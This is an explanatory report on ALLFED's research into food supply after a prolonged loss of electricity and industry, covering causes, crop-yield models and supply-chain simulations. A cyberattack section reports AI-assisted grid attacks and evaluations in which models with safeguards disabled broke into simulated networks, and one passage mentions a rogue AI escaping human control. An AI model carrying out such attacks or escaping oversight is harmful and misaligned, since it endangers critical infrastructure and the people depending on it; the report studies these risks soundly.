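# ALLFED's research on feeding people after a loss of electricity and industry

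## What loss of industry means and what could cause it

The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) is a small nonprofit that studies how people could eat after a catastrophe big enough to break the world's food system. David Denkenberger, a mechanical engineer, and Ray Taylor founded it in 2017. The year before, Denkenberger and colleagues had presented an early paper, *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled*, at a disaster-risk conference. ALLFED began as a project within another American charity and later became a charity in its own right, according to its website. In 2025 it had to halve its budget after a key funder cut back, according to its review of that year.

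In a loss of industry, electricity fails across a continent or the whole world for months or years, and most factories, fuel production and machines stop with it. ALLFED's later papers call this global catastrophic infrastructure loss, or GCIL. Farms still have sunlight, soil, seed and rain, but they lose their industrial inputs, which are the synthetic fertilizer, pesticides, fuel, machinery and powered irrigation they buy from industry. Much of ALLFED's work concerns a different catastrophe, nuclear winter, the years of cold and dim sunlight that soot from burning cities could cause.

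### From a blackout to a food crisis

An ordinary blackout ends because the rest of the economy is still running. Repair crews have diesel and working phones, depots have spare parts, and neighboring regions can send power. A long, widespread blackout removes these resources one after another.

Fuel production stops soon after the grid does because oil and gas fields, refineries and pipelines need electricity, and backup generators run only until their tanks are empty. City water depends on electric pumps, as does irrigation on many farms. Phones and the internet stop working as batteries and generators run out. Payments fail too. *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, opens with an imagined 2030 in which Americans cannot get money from their banks or buy food and petrol during mass power outages. Food can then sit in warehouses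 because there are no trucks to move it and no working tills to sell it.

In *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) estimate that the world has only a few months of stored food. With so little preparation, they expect it to run out before industry returns.

A loss of industry would also reduce later harvests. Factories make nitrogen fertilizer by combining nitrogen from the air with hydrogen, mostly from natural gas, under heat and high pressure. They cannot do this without power and gas, and tractors cannot run without diesel. Farmers would still have some supplies for the first season. Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023), in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, call the first year phase 1 and the time after it, when the stocks are gone, phase 2. They estimate that yields of four staple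 crops would be 35% to 48% lower in phase 2. The loss of industry would therefore cause two food problems that need different remedies. In the first weeks, food would exist but little of it could be transported, and from the second year there would be much less food.

The blackout lasts longer because the people who would repair the grid need fuel, phones, spare parts and food, all of which depend on the grid.

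The size of the affected area matters as much as how long the failure lasts. If one continent loses power, factories elsewhere can still build transformers and farmers elsewhere still have fertilizer. Denkenberger and colleagues estimate that a regional loss in an important farming area could reduce food production by about 10%. They say nobody knows how other countries would respond; they might help, do nothing, or conquer the affected region. In a global loss, there would be no unaffected countries to help or invade. Countries whose farmers buy little from industry would lose less of their harvest, but Moersdorf and colleagues point out that these countries also belong to a trading system in which a few countries, such as the United States, dominate the flows of food and fertilizer.

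The evidence for the causes is much better at the regional scale than at the global one, and nobody has a well-founded probability for either. ALLFED acknowledges on its web page *How catastrophes impact access to food* that it is still unclear how likely these threats are to end in a global catastrophe. In *It's time to consider Global Catastrophic Food Failures*, Wescombe, García Martínez and colleagues (2025) cite forecasts of a more than 10% chance this century for each of nuclear war, a large climate-changing eruption and the collapse of a major Atlantic current system. Their abstract gives no such figure for loss of industry.

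### Nuclear pulses

A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the Earth does no immediate harm to people on the ground, but it produces a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP). Gamma rays from the explosion knock electrons out of air molecules, and the Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, which makes them emit a burst of radio energy. This burst spreads at the speed of light to everything within line of sight. Wires act as antennas, so electronics suffer a surge rather like one from a strong lightning strike. A slower pulse follows, lasting seconds to minutes, as the explosion distorts the Earth's magnetic field. It has little effect on small devices, but it drives currents through long power lines into the transformers at either end.

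A nuclear explosion at high altitude produces an electromagnetic pulse that can disrupt electrical equipment far away. In July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton weapon about 400 kilometres above the Pacific, in a test called Starfish Prime, and streetlights failed in Hawaii, some 1,400 kilometres away. Hawaii's grid stayed up, but in 1962 it had no microchips for the pulse to damage. The test therefore gives only limited support to either alarm or scepticism about what a pulse would do today.

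ALLFED's authors tend towards the more severe estimates of the damage. Moersdorf and colleagues write that one detonation could affect the whole contiguous United States. Denkenberger and colleagues think an electromagnetic pulse could disable electricity over part of a continent and destroy most of the grid equipment there. In their worst case, it ruins all unshielded electronics.

The Electric Power Research Institute, which US utilities largely fund, predicted less severe effects in the best-known engineering study, published in 2019 after three years of testing and modelling. It found that a single burst could damage some of the digital relays that protect transmission lines and could cause a voltage collapse across several states. The whole national grid did not collapse in any of its scenarios, and it did not expect large transformers to fail in large numbers. It expected recovery to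 take about as long as after other very large blackouts, provided that utilities had first protected their equipment against the fast pulse.

That proviso matters a great deal, since it assumes work that utilities may not have done. The institute's funders would also have to pay for any protection it recommended, and the study dealt with transmission equipment far more than with power plants or customers' own devices. Even so, the study makes it hard to assume that a pulse wrecks most of the equipment in its footprint. A regional blackout of days or weeks seems well supported, but a year-long blackout requires further assumptions about damage, the number of weapons, or society falling apart before crews can finish repairs.

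A global loss would require several bursts over several continents. Denkenberger and colleagues name two ways this could happen: a world nuclear war, or terrorists gaining control of nuclear weapons. War seems more likely, and it would probably also burn cities, so survivors might face nuclear winter with no working electrical grid. The 2021 paper doesn't cover this combination, but ALLFED's 2025 list of papers includes one on expanding cropland under those conditions.

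### Solar storms

The Sun sometimes throws off a huge cloud of charged plasma, called a coronal mass ejection. If the cloud hits the Earth, usually after a day or more, it disturbs the planet's magnetic field. (Solar flares, the bursts of X-rays and ultraviolet light that often accompany it, disrupt radio communication but have little effect on power lines.) The changing field drives currents through the ground and long conductors, and a nearly steady current enters transmission lines through the transformers' earth connections. Because transformers are designed for alternating current, this current saturates their iron cores. The transformers then heat up and absorb reactive power, the part of the flow that maintains a grid's voltage.

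The length of the outage depends on which of these effects happens first. If the heat destroys many large transformers, the region has to wait for new ones, which are often custom-built. Moersdorf and colleagues gave the production time as 12 to 24 months, a figure that assumes working factories. If the voltage collapses first, the region loses power within minutes, but the transformers are no longer energised, so they stop overheating and operators can switch most of them back on.

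The best modern example of a solar storm disabling a grid is from March 1989, when voltage collapsed on Quebec's grid and about six million people lost power for some nine hours. The same storm ruined a large transformer at a nuclear plant in New Jersey. Engineers disagree about how common such transformer damage would be in a bigger storm. In a 2010 analysis for Oak Ridge National Laboratory, John Kappenman estimated that more than 300 large American transformers were at risk. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids, concluded in 2012 that a severe storm would most likely cause voltage collapse, and that transformer failures would mostly affect older or weaker units.

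Solar storms are usually compared with the Carrington event of 1859, which damaged telegraph lines and caused auroras over Cuba and Jamaica. Telegraphs were the only electrical network at the time, so nobody knows from experience what a storm of that size would do to a continental grid. Denkenberger and colleagues estimated in 2021 that it could disable electrical systems at high latitudes, representing perhaps 10% of the world's electricity and industry. They added that the night side of the planet would also be affected, because the magnetic field carries the disturbance around to it.

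ALLFED has since moved some way towards the sceptics. Its website now describes storms like the Carrington event as "unlikely to cause GCIL directly". ALLFED expects them to cause widespread but temporary outages, which could cascade into other problems. The page's bulleted list of causes also omits solar storms, though an earlier passage mentions an "extreme solar storm". Presumably ALLFED now worries mainly about storms much stronger than Carrington.

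Denkenberger and colleagues refer to evidence of two storms in the last 2,000 years that were much stronger than the Carrington event. The usual candidates are the events of 774/5 and 993/4, which scientists know from sudden jumps in radioactive carbon in tree rings. The carbon records high-energy particles hitting the atmosphere, whereas damage to a grid depends on how sharply Earth's magnetic field changes. The two often occur together, but a record burst of particles does not guarantee a record magnetic storm. The tree rings therefore show that the Sun can produce particle bursts far outside modern experience, but not what such an event would do to a transformer.

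### A pandemic that keeps workers at home

A pandemic could cause a loss of electricity and industry without damaging any equipment at first. Denkenberger and colleagues describe a hypothetical sequence in which a new disease spreads and power company staff stay away because they are sick, afraid, in quarantine or dead. Over some weeks, small blackouts accumulate because nobody promptly repairs ordinary storm damage. At some point electricity supply and demand fall out of balance, power stations shut down automatically to avoid damage, and too few people are there to restart them. The resulting large blackout disrupts phones, water and fuel production, which stops deliveries of spare parts. City dwellers run short of food and water and start to leave.

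Each step is plausible on its own, but the authors present the sequence as a scenario and don't estimate how many workers would have to be absent for a grid to fail. The closest thing to a test was COVID-19, which caused no such failure. Moersdorf and colleagues accept this and say the disease would have to be considerably more deadly. Denkenberger and colleagues note that a government could send soldiers to fill essential posts, but reply that soldiers can also fall ill and that, with a severe enough disease, it might be rational for people to withdraw from crowded industrial life altogether.

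A pandemic could reduce the workforce everywhere in the same season, whereas an electromagnetic pulse or a solar storm would affect a limited area. A pandemic could also do harm more slowly if countries closed their borders to trade for fear of infection, cutting off imports that other countries' industries need.

### Cyberattacks and the part AI might play

People can also break a grid on purpose. An armed attack on a California substation in 2013 disabled 17 transformers, and Denkenberger and colleagues report that repairs and improvements took about a month and cost roughly $100 million. The utility avoided a major blackout by rerouting power in the meantime.

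A cyberattack can reach many sites from far away, so in principle it could affect several continents, which gunmen could not. The 2021 paper cites evidence including a virus that caused an outage in Ukraine and about 200 cyber incidents that the US Department of Homeland Security handled in 2012, 41% of which involved the electrical grid. These incidents were all far smaller than the scenario. Moersdorf and colleagues acknowledge that attacks so far have been limited in scope, but they are concerned about what more advanced and motivated attackers might do.

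Cyberattacks on power systems have been worse recently than they were in 2021, but they are still small by ALLFED's standards. In December 2025, attackers tried to cut communication between Poland's renewable energy sites and grid operators but failed to cause widespread disruption, according to SC Media's *UK and EU attribute Poland power grid attack to Russia's FSB* (2026). Britain and the EU formally blamed Russia's security service in July 2026. In August, Money.pl's *Tak zatrzymali turbinę w polskiej elektrociepłowni. Pierwszy taki atak. Jest raport* (2026) reported, from the findings of Poland's computer emergency team, that the attackers had also stopped a turbine at a plant that supplies heat to about 50,000 people. In July 2026, hackers with reported links to Iran shut down a fairly small British power station for four days without affecting the national supply, according to The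 Brussels Times' *Iranian hackers shut down British power plant* (2026).

ALLFED lists cyberattacks as a growing risk, "especially as artificial intelligence (AI) programs become more powerful", and adds that hackers could come to cause massive disruption. The 2025 list of ALLFED papers covers topics as varied as pandemics, frozen water pipes and financial contagion, but it includes no study devoted to modelling an AI-enabled attack. The 2023 yield study assumes the grid is already down, so its results neither support the claim about AI nor depend on it.

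*Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, considers an AI-enabled attack on the American grid that does $100 billion of economic damage. It estimates that an attack on that scale would require a blackout of around 100 million people for roughly a week, four orders of magnitude more disruption than any grid cyberattack on record. The arithmetic is right, since that blackout would total 700 million person-days, while the Ukrainian attack of December 2015, which cut off about 225,000 customers for up to six hours, came to about 56,000 customer-days.

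Loss of industry would be far larger than even GovAI's scenario. A year without electricity across the United States would be nearly 180 times as large, and a year without it worldwide more than 4,000 times as large.

GovAI's researchers conclude that attackers are limited by their capacity to coordinate many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. They found no single technical hurdle that AI might remove. A few leading states may already have that capacity, but fear of retaliation restrains them outside open war. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) assumes similar restraint. The state-level attacker in its model for large infrastructure wants to cause billions of dollars of damage without provoking unequivocal retaliation. One of the paper's grid scenarios leaves about a million customers without power, a hundredth of GovAI's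 number.

Whether GovAI's finding is reassuring depends on what one expects of AI. If attackers mainly lack a large staff of skilled people working together, software agents working in parallel are a fairly direct substitute. There are signs of such a shift. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), published on 24 November, says Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The centre found the attackers faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they exploited no new kinds of weakness, and it judged that good ordinary security would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), published on 5 December, warns of AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against several critical infrastructure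 sectors around the world. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is the US government's prescribed term for AI. The FBI warning describes break-ins and stolen data, but no blackouts.

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run, without human help, while an earlier model never did. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards. The attacker GovAI describes would need to break into dozens to hundreds of real networks, run by people who will be trying to restore power. Defenders can use AI too. Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026) reports that US officials use it to find weak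 points in the grid and to model how critical systems depend on one another.

ALLFED's modest claim that stronger AI raises the cyber risk now has decent support. So far, the only support for the larger claim, that more frequent intrusions would lead to a continent losing power for a year, is the argument that it is possible. GovAI's researchers add that an AI that could let people with little skill carry out a $100 billion grid attack would likely pose more serious risks in other domains.

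Denkenberger and colleagues also mention in passing that AI could lead to a loss of industry without an attack on the grid. People might cut the world's electricity themselves to stop a rogue artificial general intelligence, a system that can do everything humans can and has escaped their control. Shutting off the power this way would presumably not damage the transformers.

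## How much food could be grown without industry

Whatever caused the blackout, stored food would run out within months, and people would then depend on what farmers could grow without diesel, synthetic fertilizer or electric pumps. In 2016, ALLFED's researchers estimated those harvests from historical yields, and in 2023 they used a statistical model. The 2023 yield estimates are more careful, but the 2016 paper also estimates how many people the harvest could feed.

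### An estimate from preindustrial yields

In *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled*, Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues assumed that yields would fall to preindustrial levels. They had little data on those levels. Japanese rice yields in 1870 were about 40% below the world average for 2000, and American wheat yields in 1860 were about 70% below it. After allowing for growth in yields since 2000, they settled on a fall of 60% from today's average.

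ALLFED's researchers consider this estimate cautious. Farmers now know much more about fertilizer and pests than they did in 1860, and in some studies organic yields are only about 25% below conventional ones. But most of the people who would have to farm by hand have never done it, tools would take time to make, and some land would be infertile without pumped water.

A 60% fall would not necessarily cause famine, because the world grows far more food than people eat. Cole and colleagues start from 2.7 billion tonnes of grain a year, which is about 1.9 billion tonnes without the moisture and fibre. Grain supplies roughly half of all calories, so they double this to estimate total production at 3.8 billion tonnes of dry food. People need about 1.5 billion tonnes a year. Much of the rest goes to livestock, pets and biofuels, or spoils.

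Most of their measures redirect this surplus. People would stop giving edible crops to animals and biofuel plants, slaughter the animals not used for work, and dry the meat over wood fires. More careful harvesting, storage and drying would halve post-harvest losses, which are now about 35%. To replace synthetic fertilizer, farmers would plant many more beans and other legumes, whose roots host bacteria that take nitrogen from the air. They would also spread human and animal waste, along with ash from wood dug out of landfills. The ash supplies potassium but little phosphorus.

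Draught animals would replace tractors. The world has about 1.4 billion cattle, or one for every 1.23 hectares of cultivated land, while a preindustrial draught animal typically worked 7.4 hectares. This is about six times as many cattle as that rate would require, though the count includes dairy cows and cattle are not always near the fields.

With these measures, Cole and colleagues find that harvests would provide 2,400 kilocalories per person per day, or 115% of human needs. But Europe would have only 1,300 and Africa 1,800, while North America would have 5,500. Cole and colleagues therefore propose moving 280 million people out of Europe and 160 million out of Africa, with 400 million going to North America and 40 million to Oceania. Wind-powered ships would carry them there and bring grain back. The researchers seem to have chosen these numbers to leave just enough food for those who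 stay. Europe had about 740 million people, and if 280 million left, those remaining would have about 2,100 kilocalories each instead of 1,300.

If this were not enough, people could clear forest. Without chainsaws, they would strip a ring of bark from each tree, wait for the tree to die and dry, then burn it. The researchers estimate that farming all the world's forested land as well would meet 380% of food needs, assuming forest soil yields as much as existing fields. They treat clearing as a last resort, partly because it would destroy species and because smoke from very large fires could cool the climate.

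The paper doesn't show how it converts tonnes to calories, but this reconstruction matches its result. Dividing 3.8 billion tonnes by 2.3, the paper's ratio of present to preindustrial yields, gives 1.65 billion tonnes. At 4 kilocalories per gram, that is about 2,400 kilocalories per person a day for 7.4 billion people.

That sum leaves out food lost after harvest. The authors assume that 17.5% would still be lost, and subtracting it leaves about 2,000 kilocalories. Their figures imply a need of roughly 2,090, so the 15% surplus becomes a shortfall of about 5%. Asia's supply would drop from 2,200 to about 1,800, the level at which the authors wanted to move people out of Africa.

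If this reconstruction is right, preindustrial yields would not quite feed everyone, even with perfect sharing. Feeding everyone would then also require food from other sources, such as fishing, new fields and crop residues. But the 5% gap is small compared with the uncertainty in a yield figure based on two historical comparisons, so the estimate is best read as close to break-even.

### A model of four crops

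Moersdorf and colleagues compared present-day farms with each other instead of using the historical comparison. They used corn, rice, soybean and wheat yields from around 2010 on a world grid of 5-arcminute cells, each about 9 kilometres across at the equator. For each cell, they also had data on nitrogen and pesticide use, the share of land irrigated, climate and soil. No world map of farm machinery existed, so they inferred machinery use from a map of how farmers till the soil.

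They then fitted an equation for each crop:

ln(expected yield) = b₀ + b₁ × nitrogen + b₂ × pesticides + b₃ × irrigated share + b₄ × machinery + terms for temperature, moisture and soil

The model is a gamma regression with a log link. The gamma distribution suits quantities that cannot be negative and are occasionally very large. With the log link, each input multiplies the yield by some factor. Mörsdorf (2021) estimated the machinery coefficient for corn at 0.386 in *Simulating potential yield if industry is disabled*, the master's thesis in which the model began. Since e^0.386 is 1.47, a mechanised field should yield 47% more than an otherwise identical field without machines.

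The researchers simulated the catastrophe by putting reduced inputs into the fitted equations. In phase 1, the first year, irrigation that needs powered pumps stops, but tractors keep running and farmers share out the remaining fertilizer and pesticides. In phase 2, the tractors stop too, and the only nitrogen comes from manure. The model leaves out wood gas, which might keep some machines going.

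The assumption about tractors depends on a comparison of fuel stocks with demand. Farms use oil products equivalent to about 111 million tonnes of oil a year, and the world's above-ground diesel is estimated at 147 million tonnes, enough for about 16 months. *Feeding Everyone if the Sun is Obscured and Industry is Disabled* (Denkenberger, Cole and colleagues, 2017) derived the diesel estimate by multiplying the capacity of American fuel terminals and tank farms by five. Because the estimate measures tank capacity, tanks less than about three-quarters full would not cover a year of farming, even if farms got all the fuel. Fuel in pipelines, vehicles and filling stations would help, but many trucks also need diesel to deliver fertilizer and collect the harvest.

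Nobody had counted nitrogen stocks, so the researchers used the surplus production forecast for 2020 as a stand-in. That surplus was 14,477 thousand tonnes, against use of 118,763 thousand tonnes, which would give farmers about 12% of a normal year's supply. The researchers had no figure for pesticides and assumed a similar share.

Manure would replace little of the missing fertilizer. One head of cattle excretes about 40 kilograms of nitrogen a year, so the model's density of one animal for every 5 hectares would provide 8 kilograms per hectare. In Mörsdorf's data, the average corn-growing cell received about 120 kilograms per hectare.

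Corn yields fall by 30% in phase 1 and 48% in phase 2, and wheat yields fall by 37% and 48%. Soybean yields fall by only 15% in phase 1, probably because soybeans fix their own nitrogen and tractors are still running, but the loss reaches 42% in phase 2, once the machines stop. The loss for rice hardly changes, from 32% in phase 1 to 35% in phase 2.

The table compares the losses by continent with those in the 2016 paper, worked out from its ratios of present to preindustrial yields.

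| Continent | Fall in yield, Cole and colleagues | Food per person per day, Cole and colleagues | Fall in yield in phase 2, Moersdorf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 58% | 5,500 kcal | almost 48% |
| South America | 50% | 3,300 kcal | 44% |
| Europe | 86% | 1,300 kcal | 44% |
| Asia | 50% | 2,200 kcal | about 32% (average of both phases) |
| Oceania | 58% | 7,400 kcal | almost 48% |
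| Africa | 23% | 1,800 kcal | about 26% (average of both phases) |

The two studies give similar estimates for Africa, where most farmers buy few inputs, but very different ones for Europe. Cole and colleagues based their European figure on wheat alone, which now yields about seven times as much there as before industry. By their numbers, Europe's present harvest is worth about 9,100 kilocalories per person per day, so a 44% fall would leave about 5,100, and nobody would have to emigrate. The largest migration in the 2016 plan therefore depends on one ratio for one crop. Some places would fare much worse than the 2023 average, with predicted losses of up to 75% in parts of Central Europe.

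### How far to trust the model

The researchers fitted the equations to 80% of the cells and tested them on the rest. McFadden's ρ², a measure of fit, ranged from 0.32 for soybeans to 0.47 for corn. The researchers call this a good fit, citing a rule of thumb that 0.2 to 0.4 is excellent. That rule came from work on how people choose to travel. The test was fairly easy because the researchers picked the test cells at random and neighbouring cells tend to be alike, so most test cells would have closely resembled cells used for fitting.

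A more basic problem is that the model compares different places, while the catastrophe would change the same place over time. Mechanised farms also tend to have better seed, roads and credit, and the machinery coefficient includes some of their effect. Farms that lost their tractors would still have good seed at first, so the model may overstate the loss. It may also understate the loss, because farms without machines today have oxen, hand tools and people who know how to use them, and an American corn farm that lost its tractors would have none of these ready.

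Some coefficients clearly do not reflect cause and effect. The model predicts that rice yields would rise by more than 10% without pesticides. The authors attribute this to possible flaws in the data. In Mörsdorf's earlier version, more nitrogen was associated with slightly lower corn yields. The published version dropped phosphorus as a separate input because farmers usually apply it with nitrogen, and the model could not separate their effects.

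The equations also contain no interactions between inputs, so an extra kilogram of nitrogen raises yields by the same percentage on dry land as on irrigated land. In reality, a crop short of water can't make much use of more fertilizer. This simplification matters most when several inputs are lost at once, as they would be in a catastrophe.

The loss calculation has another problem. It compares predicted yields after the catastrophe with actual yields from around 2010. Where the prediction is higher, the change is set to zero, since losing industry would hardly improve harvests. Errors in the other direction still count as losses. Mörsdorf's thesis gives results with and without the predicted gains. Removing them increases the loss for corn from 20% to 29% in phase 1 and from 40% to 45% in phase 2.

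Other flaws make the losses look too small. The model overestimates very poor harvests, which makes farming without inputs look better than it is. In the thesis, its lowest predicted yields were at least eight times the lowest real ones. It also leaves out seed supply and farmers' skills. Most corn grows from hybrid seed, which companies breed for one high-yielding season, and there may not be enough traditional seed to plant all of today's fields. Moersdorf and colleagues expect most of the missing factors to make things worse. Mörsdorf calls the results optimistic and advises against using them for regional planning.

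These omissions partly explain why the losses are smaller than the 60% estimated in 2016. Another reason is that Cole and colleagues used nineteenth-century farms as their baseline, whereas the 2023 model is based on data from present-day farms that use few inputs, some of which grow improved varieties and benefit from modern knowledge. The model also includes irrigation that works without power.

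The amount of food people eat need not fall as much as yields, because part of the harvest now goes to animals, fuel and waste. On the 2016 paper's figures, the whole harvest is worth about 5,600 kilocalories per person per day. A 48% fall, the worst for any crop in the 2023 study, would leave about 2,900, or 2,400 after post-harvest losses of 17.5%. That is enough for everyone, if other crops fared no worse and people ate nearly all of it themselves. By the same calculation, a fall of about 55% would leave just enough. The fall estimated in 2016 is larger than that, and the one estimated in 2023 is smaller.

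The food supply could also fall by more than yields (the harvest per hectare), because without tractors farmers might not manage to plant or harvest all their land. The model assumes that they plant and harvest all of it, and that enough transport survives to deliver inputs and distribute food.

### Nuclear winter without industry

A nuclear war could cause the loss of both sunlight and industry at once. Denkenberger, Cole and colleagues put the chance of losing both at roughly 1% this century. They multiplied a 1% yearly chance of full-scale nuclear war by a 1% chance, assumed only for illustration, that it would destroy both agriculture and industry, then added some probability for other causes.

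In a 2017 scenario where half the sunlight is gone and industry has stopped, ALLFED's researchers conclude that everyone could still eat with minimal preparation. At first, people would live on stored food and on leaves killed by the cold. They would grind and press the leaves, then heat the juice until the edible part clumped together. If half the world's leaves and other soft plant matter were safe to use, the extract would feed everyone for a year and a half. Mushrooms would grow on the leftovers and on logs, and cattle and rabbits would eat what remained. Ships refitted with sails could catch enough fish to meet up to 40% of human food needs for about two and a half years, until the nutrients near the surface ran low.

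Growing mushrooms on logs would take an enormous amount of labour because workers have to drill holes for the spores. At a minute per hole with a hand drill, one worker could feed only 1.4 people, and the plan involves a billion people drilling.

Farming would take over later. The smoke would damage the ozone layer and expose crops to intense ultraviolet light, so the paper suggests using seed from the Tibetan plateau, where crops already tolerate it. If farmers started with about 25,000 square kilometres of Tibetan fields and multiplied the planted area sixteenfold each year, they would cover all tropical land in roughly three years. The paper describes its calculations as accurate "to within an order of magnitude", so the true amount of any one food could be a tenth of the estimate. The researchers expect the error to shrink when several foods are added together. The paper shows that a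 diet is physically conceivable, but it does not show that billions of hungry people could produce it in time.

ALLFED's newer work on the same scenario is much less hopeful about farming. In *Cropland expansion in a nuclear winter with loss of industry*, Monteiro, Hinge and colleagues (2025) consider a war that puts 150 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere and leaves farmers growing winter wheat with draught animals and no fertilizer. *Expansion of cropland area in a nuclear winter scenario*, a conference abstract by the same researchers, outlines the method. They use a crop model to find where crops could grow, then calculate how many animals, working hours, ploughs and hand tools the land would need, and how much the animals would eat.

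They find that the animals could work a little over 700 million hectares of existing cropland and 120 million hectares of new land, mostly in the tropics. In the 2017 plan, farmers would plant 3,000 million hectares of tropical land within about three years. The 2016 paper found more than enough cattle to work all 1,725 million hectares of the world's cultivated land, but it assumed normal sunlight and therefore better grazing.

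Monteiro and colleagues count only wheat, so their result does not rule out leaf extract, mushrooms or fish. Other crops might also do better in some places. Blouin, Rivers and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Strategic crop relocation could substantially mitigate nuclear winter yield losses* that changing which crops grow where could roughly double world food production in the worst years of a severe nuclear winter. Farmers would still need suitable seed delivered to each place, which would be much harder without industry.

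According to ALLFED's summary of the Monteiro and colleagues preprint, the wheat could feed over half the world's people by the fourth year. The abstract on the same page projects that farmers would eventually grow enough for 80% of human calorie needs, but that feeding the animals and the collapse of trade would reduce the share met to 30%. These figures are probably consistent, because the animals eat a quarter of the wheat, which would bring 80% down to about 60%, or "over half". The remaining fall to 30% would then come from some countries being unable to get their surplus wheat to the others.

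## How food supply chains and trade would fail

In Monteiro and colleagues' projection for a nuclear winter without industry, the collapse of trade seemed to halve the share of human needs that wheat could meet. A simulation of the supply chain can include this kind of loss, which an estimate of the harvest alone misses. It also tracks time, which matters because repairs made before food stocks run out prevent most of the hunger.

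Some American campaigners have warned for years that a long national blackout would kill up to 90% of the population, but nobody has published a model to support that figure.

### A model of the American food supply

Blouin, Herwix and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain*, describe their work as a first attempt to quantify how food runs short as an outage goes on. They link the food supply to five things it depends on: the electric grid, liquid fuels, the internet, transport and the workforce. Theirs is a system-dynamics model, which means that it consists of stocks, such as diesel in tanks or food in warehouses, and flows that fill and drain them:

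stock tomorrow = stock today + what arrives − what leaves

The flows depend on other stocks. Trucks need diesel and drivers, refineries need electricity and staff, and staff need food. A shortage of one can therefore cause other shortages that make the first one worse.

A made-up example shows why the length of the outage matters. Suppose kitchens and local shops hold two weeks of food, and deliveries fall to half their normal level. The stock can make up the difference for four weeks. Nobody has to eat less if the power returns after three weeks, but a year-long outage leaves people on half rations for about eleven months.

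In one of the two American scenarios, a cyberattack severely damages the grid and repairs take a few weeks or months. Food consumption drops substantially, but Blouin and colleagues think there would probably still be enough calories for everyone if people shared them fairly. In the other, a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) disables the grid across most of the continental United States and recovery takes a year, which could lead to famine. Florian Jehn, a researcher at ALLFED, writes in *The consequences of large scale blackouts* that the HEMP simulation starts with a 60% loss of grid availability. Jehn reports an optimistic and a pessimistic recovery, and in the pessimistic one food availability falls below 50% of its level before the pulse. Half of what an average American eats is a little over 1,000 kilocalories a day, and people starve on that within months.

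The pulse result depends heavily on the assumption that recovery takes a year, which fits the severe estimates of pulse damage much better than the utility industry's milder forecast. For someone who accepts the industry's view, the cyberattack result is a better guide, even to a pulse. Recovery could also take longer than a year. If the modellers fix the recovery time in advance, the model leaves out delays from hungry repair crews and empty fuel tanks, which might prolong a real disaster.

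Fair sharing matters most in the cyberattack scenario, because the conclusion that everyone could eat depends on it. If total supply fell by a quarter and half the population went on eating as before, the other half would have to live on half its usual food. In the pessimistic HEMP run there is too little food for everyone, so fair sharing could affect how many people die but could not prevent the famine.

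The model also treats the United States as a single unit. Grain in an Iowa silo counts towards the same national total as bread in a Boston kitchen, so the model already assumes some sharing between regions. Jehn would like a version that distinguishes between regions and between rich and poor people.

### What Venezuela can and cannot confirm

Blouin and colleagues tested the model against Venezuela's 2019 blackouts. The main blackout lasted from 7 to 14 March and affected all 23 states and Caracas, according to Chatham House. CSIS's *Venezuela’s Man-Made Power Outage* reported at the time that many petrol stations had stopped working, the country had lost its phone and internet service, and the state oil company could not export crude. Jehn says the model accurately reproduced the observed effects.

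The model's match with the Venezuelan blackout is decent evidence for the early part of a simulated outage, when pumps stop and deliveries falter. It is little evidence for the third month, because power returned in Venezuela before warehouses emptied and spare parts ran out. A single week also offers few chances to find errors in the model, and with five interlinked infrastructures, many different sets of assumptions could probably reproduce that week.

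Venezuela is also an odd stand-in for the United States. Its people had already lived through years of shortages, and in 2016 they had blackouts of four hours a day for 40 days. They may have been better prepared for a power cut than Americans would be, but they may also have had less food at home. It's hard to know which effect was larger.

Looting could make it hard to distribute food fairly. CSIS reported widespread looting, including of food stores, within days of the blackout in Venezuela. The country was in a deep political and economic crisis, so people elsewhere might act differently. New Yorkers looted on a large scale during the 1977 blackout but hardly at all during the one in 2003, though both ended in about a day, before anyone was seriously hungry. Even without looting, people who fear a shortage buy more than they need. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?*, a review of catastrophic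 risks, cites a prediction that a grid failure caused by a solar storm would set off panic buying of petrol, bottled water and non-perishable food. It adds that the public's response is harder to model than the damage to each industry.

### From the first hours to the next harvest

*Was bei einem Blackout geschieht* ("What Happens During a Blackout") is the fullest account of what fails and when. Thomas Petermann and colleagues wrote it in 2011 on a mandate from the German government. They interviewed experts and examined society sector by sector, without using a model. Jehn's post summarises the book. A HEMP over the United States would probably cause failures in a similar order, but some would come sooner because the pulse could also damage the backup equipment that hospitals and airports rely on.

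Electric trains stop within minutes. Landlines fail at once or within hours, and mobile networks become overloaded and then fail as their base stations lose power. Drivers can use the fuel in their tanks, but filling stations cannot pump more, so private driving falls sharply after the first 24 hours. Food is plentiful at this stage, but people may be unable to pay for it without cards or cash machines, or to cook it.

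Over the next few days, shops run out of food because most keep little in the back and depend on frequent deliveries. Frozen food thaws, and animals in closed barns die within hours or days once the ventilation and heating stop. Many banks close, so cash becomes scarce. Warehouses may still hold large reserves, but these are hard to deliver because head offices can't find out which shops need what, and trucks are running short of diesel.

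Petermann and colleagues expect medical care to break down almost completely by the end of the first week. They think predictions beyond this point are mostly impossible, so the American simulation is most useful for the period after the first week, which the Venezuelan test doesn't cover either. At this stage, shortages of fuel and workers would limit the food supply. Outside help would arrive slowly because ports largely stop when their loading equipment has no power.

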